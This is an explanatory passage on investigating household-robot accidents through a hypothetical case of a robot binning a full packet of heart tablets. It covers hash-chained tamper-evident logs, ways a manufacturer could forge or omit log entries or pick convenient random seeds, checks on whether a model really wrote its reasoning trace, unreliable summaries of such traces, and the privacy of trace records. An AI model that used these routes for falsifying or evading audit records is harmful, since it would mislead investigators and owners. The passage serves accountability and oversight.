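An update can replace the model before anyone has noticed that the tablets are missing. Keeping the old model takes little storage. A model with seven billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 14 GB, and one copy is enough for every robot that ran that version. Fifty versions would fill 700 GB, less than a week of continuous video from one home. The manufacturer would also have to keep the surrounding software and settings. If each robot's model changed through learning in its own home, the manufacturer would need separate copies for every robot, which would take far more storage.

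Models in the cloud are harder to replay because the batch problem applies in full and the provider may replace its chips, software or model without telling the robot's owner. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time. OpenAI lets customers set a seed and returns a code, the "system fingerprint", that helps track changes in its system. If the code has changed since the incident, the investigator knows the system is different but can't use the code to restore the old one.

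Zhao and colleagues therefore log a cloud model's output and reuse it in the replay instead of calling the model again. If a cloud planner wrote "Put the empty packet in the bin", the investigator can feed that command to the onboard model and see where the arm goes. However, the investigator can't tell whether the planner would have written a different command if the picture had shown a visibly full packet. Only the provider could test that, and only if it still had the planner.

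### Making alterations detectable

The draft standard's checksum doesn't protect against deliberate changes. A tamper-evident record needs a hash, a chain of hashes, a signature and a copy of the latest hash kept outside the manufacturer's control.

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, which Fernández-Becerra and colleagues use, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. If someone changes a single letter of the data, the hash changes completely. No one knows a practical way to find different data with the same hash.

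A chain links the entries by including each hash in the calculation of the next. If Mᵢ is entry number i and hᵢ its hash, then

hᵢ = hash(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ Mᵢ)

The double bar means the recorder joins the previous hash and the new entry into one string. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues start the chain with the hash of 32 random bytes, so that two recordings that begin with the same message have different hashes.

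Suppose a company expert was steering the robot that evening, and an employee later wants to hide this by changing the second of three entries. The table uses invented four-character hashes, and the chain starts from 51d0.

| Entry | Original content | Original hash | Content after the change | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18:03:40 Command: tidy the living room | a3f7 | Unchanged | a3f7 |
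| 2 | 18:03:55 Control passes to remote expert | 08bc | 18:03:55 Control stays with model | 6e21 |
| 3 | 18:04:11 Gripper closes | e94d | Unchanged | 37fa |

If the employee changes only the words, an investigator who recomputes the hash of entry 2 gets 6e21 but finds 08bc in the record. If the employee also replaces 08bc with 6e21, the recomputed hash of entry 3 is 37fa, which doesn't match the recorded e94d. Deleting entry 2 would also cause a mismatch at entry 3.

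A careful employee would replace every hash from entry 2 onwards. The altered chain would then be consistent, and nobody could tell from the record alone that it had been changed.

A digital signature makes this harder. The robot signs the latest hash with a secret number called a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An employee without the private key can't sign 37fa. But the manufacturer may have installed the private key or be able to obtain it, and could then sign the altered chain too.

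A copy of e94d held by someone else solves that problem. The robot could send its latest signed hash to the woman's phone once a minute, and the hashes alone would total about 46 kB a day. If the manufacturer later produces a chain that ends in 37fa, comparing it with the hashes on the phone shows that the record has changed. The comparison would also show if somebody had cut off the end of the chain, which can't be detected from the chain alone because the remaining entries are still consistent.

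The signature also protects the manufacturer, because the woman can't forge it. Without a signature, the company could object that she had typed a false hash into her phone. Once she holds the signature, the company can't withdraw it. The phone doesn't need the images or sentences for this, and the hash doesn't disclose them.

The record is protected only after the hash has left the robot. If the robot sends one hash a minute, someone has less than a minute to alter the latest entries undetected. If the home network fails overnight, they can do so until the connection is restored.

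A recorder can chain the hashes of images instead of the images. If the manufacturer later deletes an image to save space or protect the household's privacy, an investigator can still check the rest of the chain. If the recorder also entered a hash of the model file whenever the robot started up, an investigator could check whether the copy the manufacturer hands over is the one that was running.

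### False entries and missing ones

A chain can show that an entry has not changed since the outside copy was made, but not whether the entry was true. If the neural network wrote that a full packet was empty, or a faulty sensor reported an open gripper as closed, the chain preserves the mistake.

The manufacturer is the hardest party to guard against. It writes the software that creates the entries, and it may later be the defendant in a claim over the tablets. Software that wrote "Control stays with model" during every expert session would produce an intact chain of false entries. It could also leave out the handover. Numbering the entries wouldn't reveal the omission, because the software would give the next number to the next entry it wrote. Requiring the robot to write an entry every second makes gaps easier to spot, but a complete series of routine entries can still omit the handover.

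To catch this, an investigator needs evidence from outside the robot's software. The home router might show a long video connection at 18:04, and the owner's phone might show that she had approved an expert session. A recorder built by another company and connected directly to the motors could confirm the movements, but not whether a model or a person had commanded them.

An investigator can also test whether the model would have written the stored reasoning trace. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a method for language models that works even when rerunning the model doesn't reproduce the text exactly. Many systems choose each token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. The investigator feeds the recorded text into a trusted copy of the model, recreates the noise from the stored seed, and checks whether each recorded token has the highest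 total. If it doesn't, the gap between its total and the highest one shows how badly it fits.

In tests with honest providers, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and those that differed usually had only two or three plausible alternatives. Within 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished the correct model from a cheaper version with its numbers rounded to four bits. Karvonen and colleagues caution that single tokens usually give too little evidence, and the sentence about the packet has about eight. The trace from the whole evening would give a more reliable result.

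A manufacturer could still cheat by trying different seeds until the model wrote a convenient sentence, which would take few tries if "empty" and "full" were almost equally likely. The robot should therefore enter the seed in the chain before the model starts writing. Karvonen and colleagues also describe a faster check that compares stored fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. They point out that this check alone doesn't prove the model wrote the text, because someone could invent a sentence, run it through the model and store the resulting fingerprints.

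### Blockchains and simpler copies

Several researchers have proposed keeping the outside copy on a blockchain. A blockchain is a series of linked data blocks copied across many computers, whose operators follow common rules for adding blocks. To change an old entry, someone would have to change every later block and get the other computers to accept the result.

Fernández-Becerra and colleagues designed such a system for Ethereum, a public blockchain. The messages stay in a ROS bag and only their hashes go to the blockchain. Anyone can check whether a smart contract, a program on the blockchain, holds a particular hash and in which block. Only the contract's owner can add or update hashes, so a manufacturer that owns the contract still decides what to submit.

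The design protects only some of the messages, because hashing too often caused the recorder to lose data. With one hash for every 100 messages on a topic, the recorder lost less than 5% of messages compared with unprotected recording. With one for every 10, losses could exceed 30% on topics with around 100 messages a second or more. The other messages don't enter the chain, so someone could alter them without changing any hash. At the camera's rate of about 26 images a second, hashing one image in 100 would protect one about every four seconds, so only two or three images from the nine seconds that the gripper held the packet would be protected.

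Fernández-Becerra and colleagues also varied the interval by topic, protecting every message on the slowest topics and one in 1,000 on the fastest. Losses stayed below 10% on every topic. Varying the interval is a sensible way to protect rare but important messages, such as a change of control. A recorder could also hash everything it writes in each second as a single block, which would cover every message with one link in the chain per second.

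The 108 test runs and the blockchain were both simulated, so the results don't show what the transactions would cost on the real Ethereum network or how long they would take. The researchers compared their system with unprotected recording but not with a simpler outside copy, so the results can't show that a blockchain was necessary.

The woman's phone could hold the same hashes for free, and an independent time-stamping service could hold a second copy in case she lost the phone. An insurer or consumer organisation could do this for thousands of robots. The robot could also combine each day's hashes into one and publish only that, making public posting much cheaper.

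The one real advantage of a public blockchain is that no single holder can lose, alter or withhold the copy. This could matter if the manufacturer went bankrupt or had influence over the time-stamping service. But frequent public entries could reveal when a robot was active, and therefore something about the household's routine. A private blockchain avoids this, though Fernández-Becerra and colleagues note that its authorised members might be able to recalculate the later blocks after a change. If those members were all robot manufacturers, the woman would have little more reason to trust it than to trust the manufacturer's own server.

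For one household robot, storing a signed hash on the owner's phone and another with an independent service would probably give most of the protection of a blockchain with a much simpler system. Neither the hashes nor a blockchain would reveal that the software had left out the expert's session, so the money for a blockchain might be better spent on an independent check of the software that writes the log.

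## How investigators and software turn a record into an explanation

Even with an intact record and a working copy of the old model, an investigator still has to work out what happened to the tablets. In some robot designs, a separate program called the ethical governor handles ethical decisions. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) claims that a record of such a robot's ethical reasoning just before an accident would let an investigator "discover exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". A robot that runs on a neural network has no such program to read out, so an investigator has to combine its record with other evidence.

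### Rose's fall

The RoboTIPS project designed a procedure for investigating robot accidents and tried it on invented and staged ones. In their 2020 paper, Winfield and colleagues borrow three questions from established accident investigation: what happened, why it happened, and what to change so that it doesn't happen again. They propose a team of at least five people, including an experienced investigator as leader, one independent expert on robots and another on how people interact with them, a senior manager from the place where the accident happened, and a senior engineer from the manufacturer.

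The team gathers witness statements, photographs and recorder data, and agrees on the facts before it looks for causes. It then applies why-because analysis, a method Ladkin and colleagues developed for systems that involve both people and machines. The investigators draw a graph with the accident at the top and its causes below. They count one event as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. The graph also includes "unevents", things that should have happened but did not.

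Winfield and colleagues apply the method to Rose, the woman in their care-robot example, who slipped after climbing on a chair to reach a cupboard. Her robot's recorder shows that its connection to her smart-home hub kept failing over the previous 24 hours, its sensors were producing wrong readings, and it had asked aloud for help with the connection. The recorder contains no entry for the fall. A cleaner tells the team that she wipes the robot with disinfectant every week, which probably explains the bad sensors. Rose had also forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet.

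The resulting graph has two accidents at the top, the fall and the missing alarm. The robot didn't cause the fall. It had several ways to detect one, but it was too far away to hear Rose, its own sensors were damaged, and the bracelet and the sensors in the flat could reach it only through the hub. The team's first recommendation is a backup connection over the mobile network. Investigators needed both the recorder and the cleaner, because the recorder would have revealed the faulty sensors but not the disinfectant, which the cleaner would not have known was relevant. The researchers invented both the accident and the evidence, so the case illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

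### Twenty-two neighbours

In November 2020 the project interviewed 22 volunteers online about Rose's accident. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) describes how each volunteer played a neighbour who finds Rose on the floor. A researcher narrated the story over drawings of the flat and asked what the volunteer would do. At some point every volunteer heard the robot ask for help because it could not connect to the internet.

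Immediately afterwards, the researcher played the manager of the housing complex and asked what the neighbour had seen and done. Several volunteers did not mention that the robot had spoken or moved closer, even when the researcher asked about it. An event log would contain both the speech and the movement. In the tablet case, the robot might have asked the woman whether it could clear the table, and she might have said yes and forgotten by morning.

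Seven volunteers also tried to get the robot working again, for example by looking for a reset button. In a real accident, this could destroy evidence if a restart cleared the recorder's memory or if the robot resumed work and recorded over the old data.

Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the format had limits. Still drawings could not show the robot bumping into Rose's legs, and only two volunteers considered that possibility. Some volunteers may have chosen actions that involved robots because they knew the study was about robots. The interviews show what kinds of detail witnesses can leave out, but not how often people forget them after a real emergency.

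### An accident with an exoskeleton

In February 2024 the project staged an accident with a real exoskeleton, worn on the upper body to help with lifting. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise. Volunteers played a warehouse worker called Paul, his co-worker Mike, a second supervisor, a manager and a paramedic, and one of the researchers played the manufacturer's expert. The recorder stored twelve values a second, including readings from sensors on the arm muscles, the signals that activated the elbow motors, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

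In the story, Paul and Mike argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Paul ignores advice to take a break and goes on lifting boxes without a supervisor. A box falls on his face and knocks him unconscious. He later claims that the exoskeleton stopped responding. His manager suspects that Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

Two investigators who did not know the story arrived after the performance, inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and then examined the data. They could decide between Paul's account and the manager's because every value the recorder was still receiving had dropped to zero when he fell. This pointed to a loss of power, and the organisers had indeed disconnected it. The investigators could learn about the argument, the manager's advice and the supervisor's absence only from the witnesses.

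The investigators could not determine whether Paul had pushed Mike. The recorder showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested that he had not. But an unplanned fault kept the muscle readings out of the record, so the investigators had little confidence in this conclusion. The recorder also measured only the elbows, and a person can push someone from the shoulder or with their whole body.

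Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of the power loss, but they also acknowledge that a broken recorder could have produced them. They therefore recommend a "heartbeat", a regular entry showing that the robot is switched on and working. The zeros also don't show why the power failed.

The investigators found the data hard to read and wanted software that could plot values over time or replay them as an animation. In hindsight, they thought they should have examined the data before the interviews so that they could ask more precise questions. But they also saw a danger in starting with a log, which can be persuasive but misleading because it records only part of what happened. A reasoning trace increases that danger, because someone who has read "The empty packet goes in the bin" may look for an empty packet in every image that follows.

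Such staged accidents can reveal missing entries and show whether outsiders can use a recorder. They are less useful for estimating how often an investigation would succeed. The organisers chose a fault that is obvious in the data, and Carl Macrae, who led the investigation, had co-written the project's 2020 framework. The exoskeleton also had no AI model that wrote reasons, so nobody had to judge whether a written reason was true.

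### Logs that only engineers can read

The investigators struggled with the exoskeleton's data even though its recorder had at most twelve values to store each second. *Robotic Journaling* (Ho, Morrell and colleagues, 2025) covers 536 pages of logs from 151 days of field tests. In these tests, a NASA team ran walking, wheeled and flying robots through mines, caves and tunnels. The logs mixed machine messages with operators' notes, and a typical entry read "H4 going even though mission bpmn stopped".

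The researchers met the operators several times to compile a codebook of abbreviations and jargon. They first translated the logs line by line, which preserved the order of events but was tiresome to read. Later they combined several entries into each paragraph, producing 228 pages of ordinary prose.

The best argument for software that explains records is that the woman's daughter could not use the robot's log without a translation, even if she had the complete log. Few families could pay an engineer to spend days investigating what happened to a packet of tablets.

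In one example printed in the same study, the readable translation of a log leaves out the times given for each group of entries and a note that part of the mapping system crashed on the base station. The translators had worked with the operators and were looking for patterns of trust in a team, so these omissions may not have mattered to them. In an accident inquiry, similar omissions could remove the cause from the account. Ho and colleagues now want to automate the translation with a language model, and they advise having a person check the results.

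### Putting questions to a recorder

Software can answer questions about a log instead of translating all of it. In *Towards Explainable and Trustworthy Collaborative Robots through Embodied Question Answering*, Kunze, Gunes and colleagues imagine an investigator questioning a factory robot after its arm has injured someone. The investigator asks what the robot was doing on Monday between ten and eleven, whether it was working alone and whether it detected unusual forces. The robot answers that somebody entered the workspace at 10:29 and that it detected unusual forces at 10:34.

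The proposed system stores the recorder's data in a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as "gripper – held – packet 2". Software finds the part of the graph that matches the question, a neural network selects the relevant facts, and a language model turns them into an answer. An investigator can see which facts the language model received. But Kunze and colleagues admit it is hard to guarantee that the model reasons properly from those facts, and they report no test results.

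A more common method is retrieval-augmented generation. Software splits the log into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question the same way, picks the passages with the most similar numbers and gives them to a language model with the question. The model doesn't need to read the whole log, but it can't use a passage that the search missed.

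Suppose the daughter asks, "Why did the robot throw the packet away?" The search would probably find the sentence about the empty packet, because it shares several words with the question. It might miss "Control passes to remote expert", written sixteen seconds before the gripper closed, because that entry mentions neither a packet nor a bin. The language model could then give a clear but wrong answer, even though the answer is consistent with every passage the model received.

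### The 2024 study

Fernández-Becerra and colleagues tested this method together with their tamper-evident log. The robot in their simulated hospital had to visit three places. The researchers set up three scenarios:

- In the first, nothing was in the way.
- In the second, an obstacle blocked the planned route to the second place, and the robot had to go round it.
- In the third, another obstacle also blocked the only door to the first place, so the robot gave up on that goal and went on to the others.

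The raw log was too technical for the language model to use well, so a separate program turned important messages into sentences. A status code of 2, for example, became "Navigation to the goal number 1 is in progress." The language model, a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, worked from these sentences, so it depended on which messages the program's developers had thought worth translating.

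The researchers asked 16 questions six times in each scenario, which gave 288 answers. GPT-4, a stronger language model, compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it right or wrong. It also scored each answer from 0 to 10 for accuracy, helpfulness, conciseness and coherence. The table shows how often the answers were correct.

| Topic | Questions | Example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
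| Overview | 2 | How has the navigation task proceeded? | Around 75% or more in all scenarios, after a change to one question |
| Changes of route | 3 | Why did the robot re-plan the route? | Consistently high |
| Goals reached | 4 | How many goals have been reached by the robot? | Fairly high in the first two scenarios, lower in the third |
| Places and speeds | 4 | Where is the second location or goal located? | Over 50% in the first scenario, about 70% in the second, over 75% in the third |
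| Steps of the navigation program | 3 | Did any node from the Nav2 Behavior Tree fail during navigation? | Above 75%, with a drop in the third scenario |

The third scenario is the most like an accident, because something went wrong in it. The model sometimes failed to detect that the robot had started toward a goal and later abandoned it. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues suspect that the search retrieved the wrong passage about that goal. The model also mixed up steps that had failed with steps that had since recovered.

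The marks for style did not reflect these problems. On the overview questions, answers about the two scenarios with obstacles were more coherent and concise than those about the first scenario, but less accurate and helpful. A reader who judged the answers by their clarity would have put more trust in the less accurate ones.

The test results look better than they would in an inquiry. In the third scenario, correctness on the question of what had happened was at first below 65%. The researchers then added an instruction to describe the navigation goals in order, and tested again on the same three scenarios. An investigator can't improve a question in this way without already knowing the right answer. Some of GPT-4's marks may also be wrong. The researchers cite earlier studies in which strong language models agreed with human graders in over 80% of judgments.

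Only one of the 16 questions asked why the robot had done something. The answer was an obstacle, which the robot's hand-built navigation software had detected and reported. No program would have reported the cause in this way for the tablets. Llama 2 also accepts only text, so a system that uses it could repeat the robot's sentence about the packet but could not use the picture to check whether the carton was full.

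### Newer systems

Language models have improved greatly since that study, but measurements of how well they explain a robot's past actions remain scarce. *ROS Help Desk* (2025), which presents a tool for diagnosing errors in robot software, lists explanations of robot actions among the areas that lack substantial research. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) collects questions that users would ask robots, partly so that developers know what to record. It notes that a language model can answer only from the information it has. A better model won't make up for a log that doesn't record who was in control.

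The most precise recent figure is for a different task, answering questions about which programs in a robot exchange messages with which. *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026) tested several models on such questions, and they answered 97.9% correctly. They gave 300 wrong answers, which implies roughly 14,000 answers in all. Of the wrong answers, 249 concerned a robot arm, 51 concerned a small wheeled robot, and none concerned a simple demonstration program.

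Of the 300 errors, 297 were on one type of yes-or-no question about messages. The models answered 108 of the 132 questions of this type wrongly at least once. Some of the other three errors involved message channels and services that did not exist in the system. An average of 97.9% can therefore hide a type of question on which a model is much less reliable, so an investigator would need to know the error rate for the type being asked. Anyone could also look up the answers to these questions in a description of the software. No published figure from 2025 or 2026 seems to show how often software identifies the real reason for a household robot's action.

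Other software looks for failures in recorded images. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check a robot's plan and how the robot carries it out. Recordings of failures are scarce, so they altered successful runs from a simulator and a real robot to create failures. The resulting collection contains about 36,000 examples, with step-by-step reasoning written by other AI models. A model trained on these failures may still miss kinds that the researchers did not think to create.

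*Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that gives a verdict on whether the robot failed and, as a separate output, explains the failure in words. Some training examples include only a verdict, so the model gets more correction on its verdicts than on its explanations. The two outputs share most of the network, but the explanation can be wrong even when the verdict is correct.

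The tablets would be a difficult case for either model. The robot grasped a packet, carried it to the bin and let go, as it had written that it would. A failure detector that checked only whether a packet was in the bin would report a success. To detect the mistake, it would have to identify from the image that the packet was full.

### A text about a text

When a language model explains the robot's behaviour from its record, it generates a new text that is partly about another generated text, the robot's trace. The robot's trace read, "The empty packet goes in the bin." A summary might read, "The robot saw that the packet was empty and threw it away." The summary turns the robot's claim into a fact, because "saw" implies that the packet really was empty. It also adds a cause, because "and" suggests that the robot threw the packet away for that reason.

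The trace and the software's summary of it can be wrong independently. Suppose the software reports the trace correctly in 95 of 100 cases, and the trace gives the real cause of the action in 60 of 100. The summary then gives the real cause in about 57 of 100 cases, and perfecting the software would raise this only to 60. A test that compares summaries with the trace would show an improvement from 95% to 100%, but would not detect the 40 cases in which the trace does not give the real cause.

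A summary also leaves out evidence that could expose a mistake. The record includes an image that may contradict the sentence about the packet, but the summary omits it. A better tool would label every statement with the number of the entry it came from, link to the image, and separate sensor measurements from what a model wrote. The daughter could check a statement like "At 18:04:10 the model wrote that the packet was empty; the image from 18:04:05 is attached", although it is less pleasant to read.

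### The robot as a witness

Accidents in the home often have no human witness, so a court may be tempted to rely on the robot's own account. A robot can't testify because it isn't a legal person, but Salvini and colleagues think a court might accept its account as evidence, as another way of presenting the stored data. They see several dangers in this.

A judge who doesn't know how household robots work may believe whatever one reports. People know that human witnesses lie and forget, and may assume that a machine does neither. Research on aircraft crews and on doctors who use decision software has documented this tendency to trust automated systems too much.

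The account may also serve a purpose other than the truth. Salvini and colleagues cite the example of a car that monitors its driver for drowsiness. A manufacturer that wants to limit its liability could set the alarm to go off at the slightest sign of drowsiness, and after a crash the record would suggest a tired driver. A robot maker could similarly set its explanation software to mention an unclear instruction whenever there was one. Each explanation might be accurate, but together they would shift attention from the robot to its owner.

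A party to a dispute can cross-examine a human witness, but to challenge a robot's account, that party needs an expert on the robot's model. Such experts are expensive, and the people who know the model best usually work for the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is the defendant, the woman would depend on its staff to test its evidence. The investigation team that Winfield and colleagues propose has the same weakness because one of its five members is the manufacturer's engineer, although the independent robot expert could check that person's work.

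Salvini and colleagues conclude that investigators should always be able to extract the raw data from the recorder, and that a robot's account should never be the sole basis of an investigation. Raw data alone would not help the woman much, as the 536 pages of field logs show. She needs a tool that makes the record readable and an independent person who can check the tool's answers against the entries. Checking the 33 characters about the packet may take a few minutes. Testing whether the sentence was the reason would take far longer, because it requires rerunning the model.

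Human testimony about robots has its own problems. Investigators told the RoboTIPS researchers that people describe social robots as shy or as behaving oddly, much as they would a person or an animal. If the woman reports that the robot "wanted to get rid of" the packet, the investigator should ask what she saw it do. It may have moved straight to the table, or picked the packet up twice.

### Questioning the tablet record

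The family should first stop the robot from working, leave it switched on if that is safe, and keep the bin. The packet may still be in the bin, and finding it would show whether it was full and perhaps whether its flap was open. The investigator then has to decide whether to start with the witness or the data, a question that divided opinion after the exoskeleton accident. A reasonable compromise is to let the woman write down what she remembers, then examine the record, and then interview her with more precise questions.

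Her first account should cover when she last saw the full packet, where she left the empty one, what she told the robot, who else was in the flat and whether anyone has emptied the bin. Most of this won't be in the record. The investigator can then work through the record in this order.

| Question | Entry or evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| 1. Is the record complete and unaltered? | The chain of hashes, the signed hashes on the woman's phone and the regular heartbeat entries |
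| 2. Who was in control at 18:04? | The start and end of each remote session, checked against the home router |
| 3. What did the robot pick up, and where did it put it? | Gripper width, force on the joints, position of the arm and the robot, and the contents of the bin |
| 4. What was on the table? | The last clear images before the grasp |
| 5. Where did the software send the arm? | The commanded path, compared with the path the joints followed |
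| 6. What did the model write, and about which image? | The reasoning trace, with the time it was finished and the image it was based on |
| 7. Would the robot do the same again, and what would change its decision? | The stored inputs, model version, settings and random seed, used in a replay |
| 8. Has it done anything similar before? | Records of other evenings on which it cleared the table |

This order puts the evidence that needs the least interpretation first and saves work. If the answer to the second question is that a company expert was steering, the investigator can skip the model's sentence and the replay, and interview the expert. If the robot's memory has no images from before the grasp, the fourth question can't be answered and the replay in the seventh is impossible. The investigator should report this gap rather than fill it with the sentence about the packet.

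Investigators read the trace sixth, after viewing the images, because it could influence what they see in them. Someone who first looks at the table in the images can write down "one carton, flap open, perhaps full" without knowing what the model wrote. If two people do this separately and disagree, the image is unclear, so a model's misreading of it would be less surprising.

Question-answering software can help at every step if the investigator uses it to find entries. It is safe to ask for "every change of control between 18:00 and 18:10", because the investigator can open the entries and search the log again for any that are missing. A question such as "Why did the robot throw the packet away?" is better left until the end, when the investigator can compare the software's answer with the findings and a wrong answer does less harm.

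The second interview can fill gaps that the record reveals. If the log shows that the robot asked a question at 18:03:50, the investigator can ask the woman whether she heard it and what she replied. If it shows an expert session, the investigator can ask who approved it.

The record has no entry for the third RoboTIPS question, how to prevent a repeat, but why-because analysis can help answer it even if the cause remains uncertain. One unevent in the tablet case is that nobody asked the woman before the packet went into the bin. If the robot had shown her the packet and waited for an answer, she would probably have kept her tablets, whether the model had misread the carton, the arm had taken the wrong one, the robot had a habit of binning small boxes or a remote operator had made the mistake. The manufacturer could therefore add a separate program, which neither the model nor an operator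 can bypass, that requires confirmation before the robot throws away anything that might be medicine. The program would have to treat every small carton as possible medicine, because the robot's judgement of what a carton contains is in doubt.

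## What a reasoning record discloses about the people in the home

An investigator who reads the tablet record to learn why a packet went in the bin will also find evidence of the woman's heart condition, her habits and anyone who visited her that evening in the camera images and reasoning trace. The robot stores such material every day, although there is rarely an accident to investigate. The trace can be the most sensitive part of the record because it contains conclusions about the household in words that anyone with access can search.

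### Conclusions in searchable words

Inferential privacy is protection against sensitive conclusions drawn from individually harmless observations. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Interaction in Embodied Intelligence Demands a Shift From Static Privacy Controls*, give the example of a robot that notices a special diet, a glucose monitor and an insulin pen, and infers that somebody in the home has diabetes. In their view, the robot violates privacy by creating and keeping this new information, more than by seeing the objects. It may later act on the information unasked or disclose it to someone else.

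Most nurses would infer diabetes from a single mention of an insulin pen. Other health details show up only when several entries are read together. Suppose the woman is prescribed one heart tablet a day, in packets of 28, and the trace mentions every empty packet that the robot throws away. If the entries are 28 days apart, she is probably taking her tablets as prescribed. If they are 40 days apart, she has missed about 30% of her doses. An insurer, or a relative who thinks she should no longer live alone, could work this out with a text search and a calendar, even if the robot's model never inferred it.

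The video shows the same packets, but two hours of chores a day add up to 730 hours of video a year from each camera, and somebody would have to watch it or run image-recognition software over it. If the robot's model reasons in text, a written description already exists as a by-product of tidying. This difference may shrink as image-recognition software gets cheaper, because a company that holds the video could produce a description later, though it would still have to decide to do so and pay for the computing.

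The line the model wrote at 18:04, "The empty packet goes in the bin", discloses little by itself because it names no person, illness or medicine. A more detailed trace of the same evening could disclose far more, as these invented entries show.

| Entry in the trace | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|
| Visible objects: mug, newspaper, reading glasses, packet of heart tablets | She has a heart condition |
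| The empty packet goes in the bin, because she has finished the tablets | She took the last one recently |
| The second cup goes in the dishwasher, because the visitor has left | Someone came to see her, and she is now alone |
| The pillows stay on the armchair, where she sleeps | Together with the tablets, that she may get breathless lying flat |

The entry saying she finished the tablets is false, because the packet was full. She did finish another packet that week. If the robot threw that one away too, the trace lists two finished packets within a few days, and a reader might suspect she took a month's tablets in a week. The camera image could correct this, but if a manufacturer stored the text and deleted the images, the false statement about her health would remain without the evidence against it.

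Robots have already drawn false conclusions in real homes. For *Designing Robots for Families*, Xu, Michaelis and colleagues (2026) lent eight families a wheeled robot with a camera and a screen for four days, to remind them about things like homework and bedtime. The robot reminded a boy of his screen-time limit while he was reading a book with a friend. It also gave a daughter a reminder meant for her mother, and it judged a playroom to be messier than it was because a door was closed. The boy found his reminder funny, but a false log entry such as "the child is using a screen" might hurt a parent in a custody dispute if the other side's lawyer found it and the picture was no longer stored. Xu and colleagues describe these errors as examples, so they don't show how often a robot misjudges a family.

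### People who did not choose the robot

The person who buys a robot can read its privacy policy and decide whether to accept it, but children, guests, carers and cleaners usually can't. The friend with the book, for example, came into the robot's view because he was visiting.

Children may appear in the record even when the camera is off. One family in the trial wanted the robot to remind their son, between 8:30 and 10:30 in the morning, to get dressed, brush his teeth and take medicine. To remind the right child, a robot has to store the schedule with his name. Another child told the researchers that the reminders didn't motivate him much, since the robot wouldn't hit him, "unless it tells my parents". His parents could learn from a stored trace that he had ignored a reminder, even if the robot didn't tell them.

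A carer who comes every morning works in front of the robot's camera, and her employer could calculate how long she stayed from entries such as "The carer has left, so the breakfast tray goes to the kitchen". The record might also identify a cleaner as the person who moved tablets from a shelf to the table. That entry could help an inquiry, but it could also cast suspicion on her for something the robot did.

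People who live together may use the record against each other. *Your robotic vacuum is a witness* (Fradella, Grispos and Joun, 2026), an article on home robots as evidence, begins with a husband in Taiwan who suspected his wife of having an affair. With a searchable trace, a suspicious partner would not have to watch video. Zhang and colleagues mention a more ordinary conflict, between a parent who wants the robot to monitor a room and a teenager who wants privacy there.

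Such people are hard to leave out of the record. A robot can skip guests only if it can distinguish them from residents, probably by comparing them with stored faces or voices. It would also have to recognise a particular carer to leave her out at her request.

### What people fear and what they ask for

Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025), in *Is it always watching?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States by video call in March and April 2024. All of them owned a smart home device and had used an AI chatbot. The researchers described an imaginary social robot that combined the features of five robots they had found on Amazon. To make the robot seem real, they claimed to be collecting feedback for its manufacturer, and they admitted the deception afterwards. They didn't mention privacy until the last part of the interview, so participants raised any earlier worries about it without prompting.

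About half of the participants were concerned about a robot collecting audio and video. Most had few worries about a robot for themselves but were concerned about one for a child. About half feared that data would leak to other people in a shared home, while only a few mentioned the privacy of bystanders. Only a few worried about what a robot might infer about them. One of them expected a robot to infer more about her than her smart speaker did, because the robot would have more information.

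Another participant said she would be glad of a robot that reminded her to take pills, but "absolutely not" if it recorded any of that information. A robot whose model writes out its reasoning before it acts would produce a record of every reminder, unless its manufacturer deliberately discarded the text.

The interviews contain little about how someone like the owner of the tablets would feel. The participants' average age was 46, and they discussed older people mainly as parents for whom they might buy a robot. Most thought the benefits for their parents outweighed the risks to privacy.

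Li, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison studied households instead of individuals for *It's like a pet. . . but my pet doesn't collect data about me* (2026). In July and August 2025, 36 people aged 3 to 67, from 15 households, came to a laboratory furnished like a living room. They met Temi, a wheeled robot of the kind that Xu and colleagues used, and knew that a researcher in the room was controlling it. The participants marked on a plan of their own home where the robot would be allowed to go. They then heard scenarios and designed features to deal with whatever bothered them. In one scenario, the robot rolls past while a woman dictates reminders aloud, including one about a surprise party.

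Every household wanted to decide when the robot could collect data and what it could keep. Some people wanted to review and delete data every night, while others thought once a month was more realistic. Most preferred storage in the home, or on a server that the manufacturer could not access. Participants also proposed separate profiles for each person and a guest mode. They suggested physical switches or lens covers because many did not trust technology companies to respect a setting. One mother compared the robot with a friend who overhears something. A friend might forget and the robot won't, but the owner can delete the robot's data completely.

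Some of these wishes conflict. To recognise each user by face or voice, the robot needs more personal data. Participants also wanted a log of who had looked at the robot's data, but that log would itself be a record of the household. One father wondered whether others could blame his family for a mistake that the robot made with a guest. If the family had deleted everything that night, it might struggle to show that the mistake was not the family's.

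Several participants would have accepted a simpler robot with fewer sensors. That may suit a robot that carries messages, but a humanoid needs its cameras to pick up a carton, so the owner of a tidying robot can choose what it stores more easily than what it senses. The study's sample was small, three-quarters of the participants were white, and nearly every household included someone with a degree. All the participants also had to imagine living with the robot after one session of up to two hours.

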